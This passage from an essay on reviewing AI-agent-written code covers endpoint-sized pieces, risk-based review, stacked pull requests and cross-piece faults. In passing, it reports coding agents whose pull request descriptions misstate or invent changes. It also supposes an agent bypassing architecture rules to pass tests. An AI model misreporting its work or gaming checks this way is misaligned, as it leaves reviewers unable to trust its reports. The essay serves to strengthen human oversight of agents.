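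Writing the proof used to take most of the effort, and AI has probably made it much easier. If teams of agents can prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, they should also be able to prove that a few thousand lines of ordinary code meet a specification. Writing the specification is now the harder part, because a person still has to decide what it should include.

Instead of specifying everything, a team could prove only that the few most harmful failures can't happen. For Bob's service, the most useful statement to prove might be that no endpoint returns a task to anyone except its owner. That covers all the endpoints together, including faults that arise between two functions, which a reviewer who sees one function at a time would miss. Someone would still have to check that the statement was right and that the proof's assumptions about logins and the database were true. Reviewers could then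 stop looking for that fault in every piece and spend their time on the behavior that nobody had proved.

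## How would review by endpoint work on AI-written code, and how small should the pieces be?

A team could keep the parts of the crowd systems that worked, fix the parts that failed, and have coding agents write the code. The procedure below does this, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Who does it | What the crowd systems lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the endpoints, the data types and who may use each endpoint | People who know the program | A second person to check the client's request |
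| 2. Write an endpoint one behavior at a time, with a test for each | A coding agent | Access to the rest of the code |
| 3. Check the finished endpoint before asking for review | The person who set the agent to work, helped by an AI reviewer | An author who stays to answer for the code |
| 4. Submit it with its specification and test results | The same person | Very little, since reviewers already saw the description and tests |
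| 5. Review any change to an interface or data type separately | The people responsible for the code that uses it | Someone to judge the effect on every caller |
| 6. Read the code, closely or lightly depending on the risk | A reviewer who knows that part of the program | A way to give risky code more attention |
| 7. Test the endpoints together and review the whole | An engineer responsible for the whole program | A regular task of this kind |

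The agent works on one behavior at a time, and the reviewer reads the endpoint once it is finished. In crowd programming, reviewers had to keep returning to the same function because strangers wrote its behaviors one at a time. An agent can write them all in one session, so there is no reason to interrupt a reviewer after each one. Working behavior by behavior is still useful because each test matches one line of the specification, so the reviewer can see which lines have no test.

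Some endpoints fail the separability test because they depend on a shared decision that is likely to change. One agent should write these endpoints together, and one person should review them together.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes a staged process with a checkpoint much like step 3. AI tools draft a description of a code change and link the change to the problem it addresses. The change's author must confirm that both the description and the link are accurate before opening the pull request. Other tools then suggest reviewers based on their expertise and current workload. This proposal has not been tested in a trial either.

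### One feature from request to merge

Suppose Bob wants his users to be able to share a to-do list. He and Mei, the engineer responsible for the service, specify three endpoints. One shares a list with somebody, one stops sharing it, and one returns everyone who can see it. They also define a data type that records the list, the other person, and whether that person can edit tasks or only read them. For each endpoint, they write down who may use it. For example, only a list's owner can share it.

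This takes time, as it did at NTT. An agent could draft the specification, but Bob and Mei would still have to make the decisions in it, and those decisions are easier to change before any code exists. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found six documents that proposed reviewing the instructions given to an agent. Four proposed this instead of reviewing the code, and two proposed doing it before reviewing the code, as Bob and Mei do.

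Sam, another developer, then sets an agent to work on the sharing endpoint. The agent writes a test and the code for each line of the specification. For example, the endpoint must refuse anyone who doesn't own the list, and it must not record the same share twice. Sam reads the result, runs an AI reviewer on it, has the agent fix what they find, and opens a pull request.

The testing software should attach the test results itself, because an agent's description of its work can be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found pull request descriptions that understated what had changed or claimed changes that weren't there. Only 1.7% of pull requests had a serious mismatch, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge. The paper suggests quick checks, such as whether the pull request contains any changes and whether the description is suspiciously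 short for the amount of code.

While writing the endpoint, the agent finds that the app can't show who owns each task, because the existing endpoint for fetching tasks doesn't return the owner's name. Adding the name changes an interface that other code relies on, so the agent puts that change in a separate pull request. Software lists all the code that calls the existing endpoint, and Mei decides on the change with the people who maintain that code. Unlike a worker in CrowdMicroservices, the agent can keep working in the meantime by using a stub, as long as somebody later runs the tests without the stub.

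Finally, Mei tests the endpoints in a sequence in which Ann shares a list with Ben, Ben reads it, Ann stops sharing it, and Ben tries to edit a task. Someone other than the agent should write tests like this, so that they don't repeat the agent's oversights.

### How closely to read each piece

A team can't read everything an agent writes with equal care, so it has to choose what to read closely. Osmani would give a configuration change an automatic check and a glance, while payment code would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check, and a careful reading by a person who owns that system. In Bob's service, the sharing code deserves a much closer reading than the code that orders tasks, because a mistake in sharing could expose private lists.

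*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* found 14 documents that propose prioritising review by risk. The software company Harness already groups the changes within a pull request by risk instead of by file. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of respondents said they assess risk to decide how much attention a pull request needs.

Rootly, which sells incident-management software, has gone further and dropped its rule that pull requests should be small. According to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026), the company now looks at how much damage a change could do, and relies on being able to undo changes and on feature flags, which are switches that turn new code off without removing it. Rootly has a point, because a ten-line change to a login check can do more harm than a thousand lines behind a flag. But switching the code off doesn't help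 Ann once a stranger has read her list, and a thousand lines are still hard to understand.

People should set the risk level when they approve the specification, before an agent has written anything. An agent that classified its own work might put a dangerous change in the lowest category by mistake. The team will also misjudge some changes, so someone could closely read a random sample of the pieces rated low-risk.

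### Do smaller changes get better reviews?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on human-written code. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review a change to a small arcade game. The change was about 100 lines long and did two unrelated things: it gave one of the enemies a new way of moving, and it reorganised code that all the enemies shared. They planted three faults in it. Half of the participants received the change as one pull request, and the other half received it as two, one for each purpose.

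| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average reviewing time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and even that could be chance, because di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. The two groups understood the change equally well. In screen recordings, people with two pull requests opened more of the surrounding code, which may be why they raised fewer false alarms.

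Splitting the change didn't help reviewers find faults, though that is the benefit most people would hope for. But 100 lines is already a comfortable size to review, and an experiment this small could miss a moderate effect. It also doesn't show what would happen if someone split 6,000 lines. The researchers divided the change by purpose, and cutting it at an arbitrary line to meet a size limit could easily have made it harder to follow.

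Reviewers in industry almost always look at very small changes, according to di Biase and colleagues, who cite a 2018 study of Google by Sadowski and colleagues. This shows that small changes are practical at scale, but it doesn't show how well Google's reviewers would do with larger ones.

The evidence on AI-written code comes from records of which pull requests people merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents, and people merged 71.5% of them. The unmerged ones tended to be larger, but only modestly. In random pairs of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one would be longer more often than the merged one, by 17 percentage points. For the number of files changed, the gap was 10 points.

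*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found no significant link between the number of files or directories an agent changed and whether its pull request was merged. Each additional commit (a saved set of edits) was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging, perhaps because changes that run into problems need more commits. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), the strongest predictor of merging was whether the pull request got any review.

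None of this shows that a large, rejected pull request would have succeeded in pieces. Large changes are often for harder tasks, which would still be hard after splitting. The same problem affects a widely quoted analysis of 1.5 million pull requests, which InfoQ (2026) mentions in its coverage of a new GitHub tool. Pull requests of 200 to 400 lines reportedly had 40% fewer defects than larger ones and were approved three times as fast. If the analysis counted defects per pull request rather than per line, shorter ones would have fewer anyway.

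Agents may not need a special size limit. Osmani quotes Faros data in which agents' pull requests are 51% larger on average, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they change fewer lines than people's, though the difference is negligible.

Pieces can also be too small. *VeeReview* (2026) measured how often agents' pull requests paired what they built with a matching check. The share rose with size up to the band the study calls large, then fell, though the result for the very largest is unreliable because the analysis cut many of them short. More than half of the pull requests that changed a single file had nothing to pair, compared with 15% of those that changed 5 to 19 files. An agent told to keep every pull request tiny might put the code in one and its tests in another, so neither reviewer could compare the two. This is a good reason to treat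 an endpoint and its tests as one piece.

### Chains of small changes

Pieces often depend on each other. For example, the sharing endpoint can't work until the data type for shares exists. A developer who doesn't want to wait for the first review can build the second change on top of the first and submit both as stacked pull requests. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) announced built-in support for them in July. Agents can create stacks too. Each reviewer sees only the changes in one layer, with a map of the whole stack shown above them.

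According to GitHub's documentation, a layer can merge only when it and every layer below it have passed their tests and reviews. When the bottom layer merges, GitHub automatically updates the ones above.

A study of an older system suggests that stacks slow down review, although GitHub's announcement quotes several happy customers. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) examined 29,580 chains of dependent changes in 15 open-source projects. Changes in a chain took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size, and went through 1.5 times as many rounds of revision. The problem was worst for changes in the middle of a chain, which had to wait for the changes below them and also held up the ones above.

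The delay varied widely between projects. In the OpenStack projects, chained changes of 30 to 99 lines typically took 324 hours to finish review, compared with 180 hours for single changes. In the ONAP projects, both took about 25 hours. In the Wikimedia projects, chained changes of fewer than 30 lines finished sooner than single ones, and the long delays affected large changes. OpenStack also runs far more automatic tests, and when someone revises one change in a chain, the changes that depend on it may need testing again. Developers probably also use chains for harder work, so the chains may not have caused all of the delay.

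I think these results favor having agents build several changes on one shared base over building a long chain in which each change depends on the one before. Most of the chains in the study had only two to four changes, so a chain of 24 would be unusual. Bob's team could review and merge the data type first, then have agents build the three endpoints on it as separate pull requests that don't wait for each other. The endpoints all depend on the data type, so it should get the most experienced reviewer.

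### What reviewers say has helped

Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies for review problems they had used or seen used, and which two had helped most. The table shows some of the answers. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, which estimates what share of the people who knew a remedy put it in their top two.

| Remedy | Used it or saw it used | Put it in their top two | Top two, among those who knew it |
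|---|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% | about 66% |
| Tell reviewers more about the intent behind a change | 36% | 26% | about 72% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% | about 48% |
| Require a change to be ready first, for example by passing its tests | 41% | 15% | about 37% |
| Block pull requests over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% | about 61% |
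| Offer training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | about 83% |

Self-review came first overall, which supports step 3. Size limits scored only 11% overall, but few people had encountered them, and among those who had, size limits did almost as well as self-review. The last column is only a rough guide, because someone who has seen just two remedies will probably name both, and teams may adopt size limits only where they expect them to work. Newman and colleagues also warn that a remedy people find helpful may not measurably improve their reviews.

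A size limit alone could make matters worse. One interviewee's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, and nobody could tell what merging one of them would do. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers wanted an AI-written change to have a limited scope, a reason, evidence beyond its automatic tests, a contributor who responds, and someone to maintain it after it is merged. Splitting the work provides only the limited scope.

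### A model with invented numbers

A simple model can show how these costs pull against each other. Suppose an agent has written 6,000 lines and the team divides them into *k* equal pieces. The total reviewing time in minutes is:

600 + 6*k* + 7,200/*k* + 2 × (number of dependencies between pieces)

All the constants are invented, so the results show how review time varies, but a real team can't use them to predict how long its reviews will take.

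- **600** is the time to read every line once, at ten lines a minute. Splitting doesn't change it. The speed is optimistic, since reviewers in the online-shop experiment were slower.
- **6*k*** is the fixed cost of each piece. A reviewer has to open it, read its specification and record a decision, and the model allows six minutes for that.
- **7,200/*k*** is the extra effort of keeping a piece in mind as a whole. The model assumes that this effort grows with the square of a piece's length, so a piece twice as long takes four times as much. Reviewers do complain about large changes, but nobody has tested whether the effort grows this way.
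- The last term allows two minutes to check each dependency, meaning a place where one piece relies on another. This figure is also untested, and it assumes that the reviewer knows the dependency exists.

The table compares a program with three dependencies per piece to one in which half of all possible pairs of pieces depend on each other. In either case, a program with only one piece has no dependencies.

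| Pieces | Lines in each | Minutes, three dependencies per piece | Minutes, half of all pairs linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 7,806 | 7,806 |
| 12 | 500 | 1,344 | 1,338 |
| 24 | 250 | 1,188 | 1,320 |
| 48 | 125 | 1,326 | 2,166 |
| 120 | 50 | 2,100 | 8,520 |

With three dependencies per piece, review takes the least effort when the code is split into 24 or 25 pieces. The exact number matters little, since half or twice as many pieces would take only about 12% more effort. 120 pieces would take nearly twice as much effort as 24, because each 50-line piece adds a fixed amount of work and its own dependencies to check.

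When half of all pairs of pieces are linked, splitting the program can still help, and the best choice is about 18 pieces. But 120 pieces have 3,570 dependencies, and reviewing them takes longer than reviewing the whole program at once.

The results depend most on the extra review time for large pieces, which is an invented figure. If it were a tenth as high, reviewing everything in one piece would take 1,326 minutes, and splitting the code into 120 pieces would take longer than that even with only three dependencies each. The best number of pieces would be about eight.

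The model also doesn't match the results of the experiment by di Biase and colleagues. For their 100-line change, it predicts that two pull requests with one dependency between them would take seven minutes longer to review than one, but participants took slightly less time with two. Six minutes is therefore probably too much for a small piece that the same person reviews right after a related one.

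Another weakness is that the model measures time and assumes that reviewers do the job properly. Nobody would spend 130 hours on a single pull request. They would skim it and approve it, so a huge piece would lead to missed faults that show up later. The model also leaves out waiting, rework and the chance to share pieces among several people.

One endpoint with its tests seems a sensible size to start with. In the online-shop experiment, the crowds wrote about 117 lines per endpoint, including tests. I wouldn't take 250 lines as a target, because a piece that long would hold about two endpoints. A team can combine endpoints if reviewers of one keep having to look at the other, and split an endpoint that is too long to follow. It should rarely split one, though, because smaller pieces gain dependencies faster than they become easier.

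### Faults that no single piece shows

A reviewer could approve every endpoint correctly and the finished program could still be wrong.

Two endpoints might duplicate logic, such as a date check, as could happen in the crowd systems. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents said that, at least half the time, they encountered code that reimplemented something already in the program. More respondents thought this had become common than thought it had become rare.

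Reviewers can catch duplicates if they know the rest of the code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. On one documentation change, for example, a reviewer recommended a more commonly used function from a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's method misses many such comments. Reviewers made them more often in larger codebases, and the pattern was similar for human-written pull requests. Crowd reviewers, who saw one function at a time, could hardly have made comments like these. A reviewer of AI-written code should get a small piece to judge but be free to search the rest of the code.

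Endpoints that are reviewed separately can have inconsistent permissions. Suppose Ann stops sharing a list with Ben. The endpoint for reading tasks checks whether Ben still has access, but the one for archiving them relies on a check elsewhere in the app that never happens, so Ben can still archive Ann's tasks. Each endpoint looks reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know about the other. A team can catch this by keeping one table of who may use each endpoint and testing that every endpoint refuses every kind of user who isn't allowed to use it.

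An endpoint that returns one task in 20 milliseconds is fast enough on its own, but if a screen calls it 200 times in a row to show a long list, the user waits four seconds. Only a test of the assembled app with a realistic amount of data will reveal this, and somebody has to act on the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to speed up existing code, found no detectable difference between merged and rejected fixes in the measurements that came with them. A project's past treatment of agents' pull requests predicted what it would merge better than the measurements did. The team should therefore set a time limit for important screens in advance and have an automatic test enforce it.

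**Architectural drift.** Bob's endpoints are supposed to reach the database only through the shared storage commands. An agent trying to pass its tests might bypass those commands once, and another agent might later copy the shortcut. One shortcut does little damage, but if ten endpoints bypass the commands, moving to a different database means rewriting all ten. A simple automatic rule can forbid endpoints from accessing the database directly. Other kinds of drift are harder to put into a rule, so Mei should regularly compare the dependencies between parts of the program with the design she approved.

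Harm can also be spread deliberately over several pieces that each look harmless.

| Fault | Check that could find it | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated logic | A search for similar code, before and after writing | The agent first, then the reviewer |
| Inconsistent permissions | A shared table of permissions, and a test of every endpoint as the wrong user | The people who approved the endpoints |
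| Slow combinations | A timed test of the assembled app with realistic data | The engineer responsible for the whole program |
| Architectural drift | Automatic rules about which code may call which, and a regular look at the whole design | The same engineer |
| Deliberately divided harm | A review of what the combined changes allow someone to do | A security reviewer who sees all the pieces |

Most of these checks need somebody who understands the whole program. Mei can leave the repetitive parts to software, and an AI reviewer with access to all the code could look for duplicates and missing permission checks every night. She still has to decide the rules. She will also find drift harder to notice if she has only seen the program one endpoint at a time, so she should sometimes read a complete path through the code, from a user's click to the database and back.
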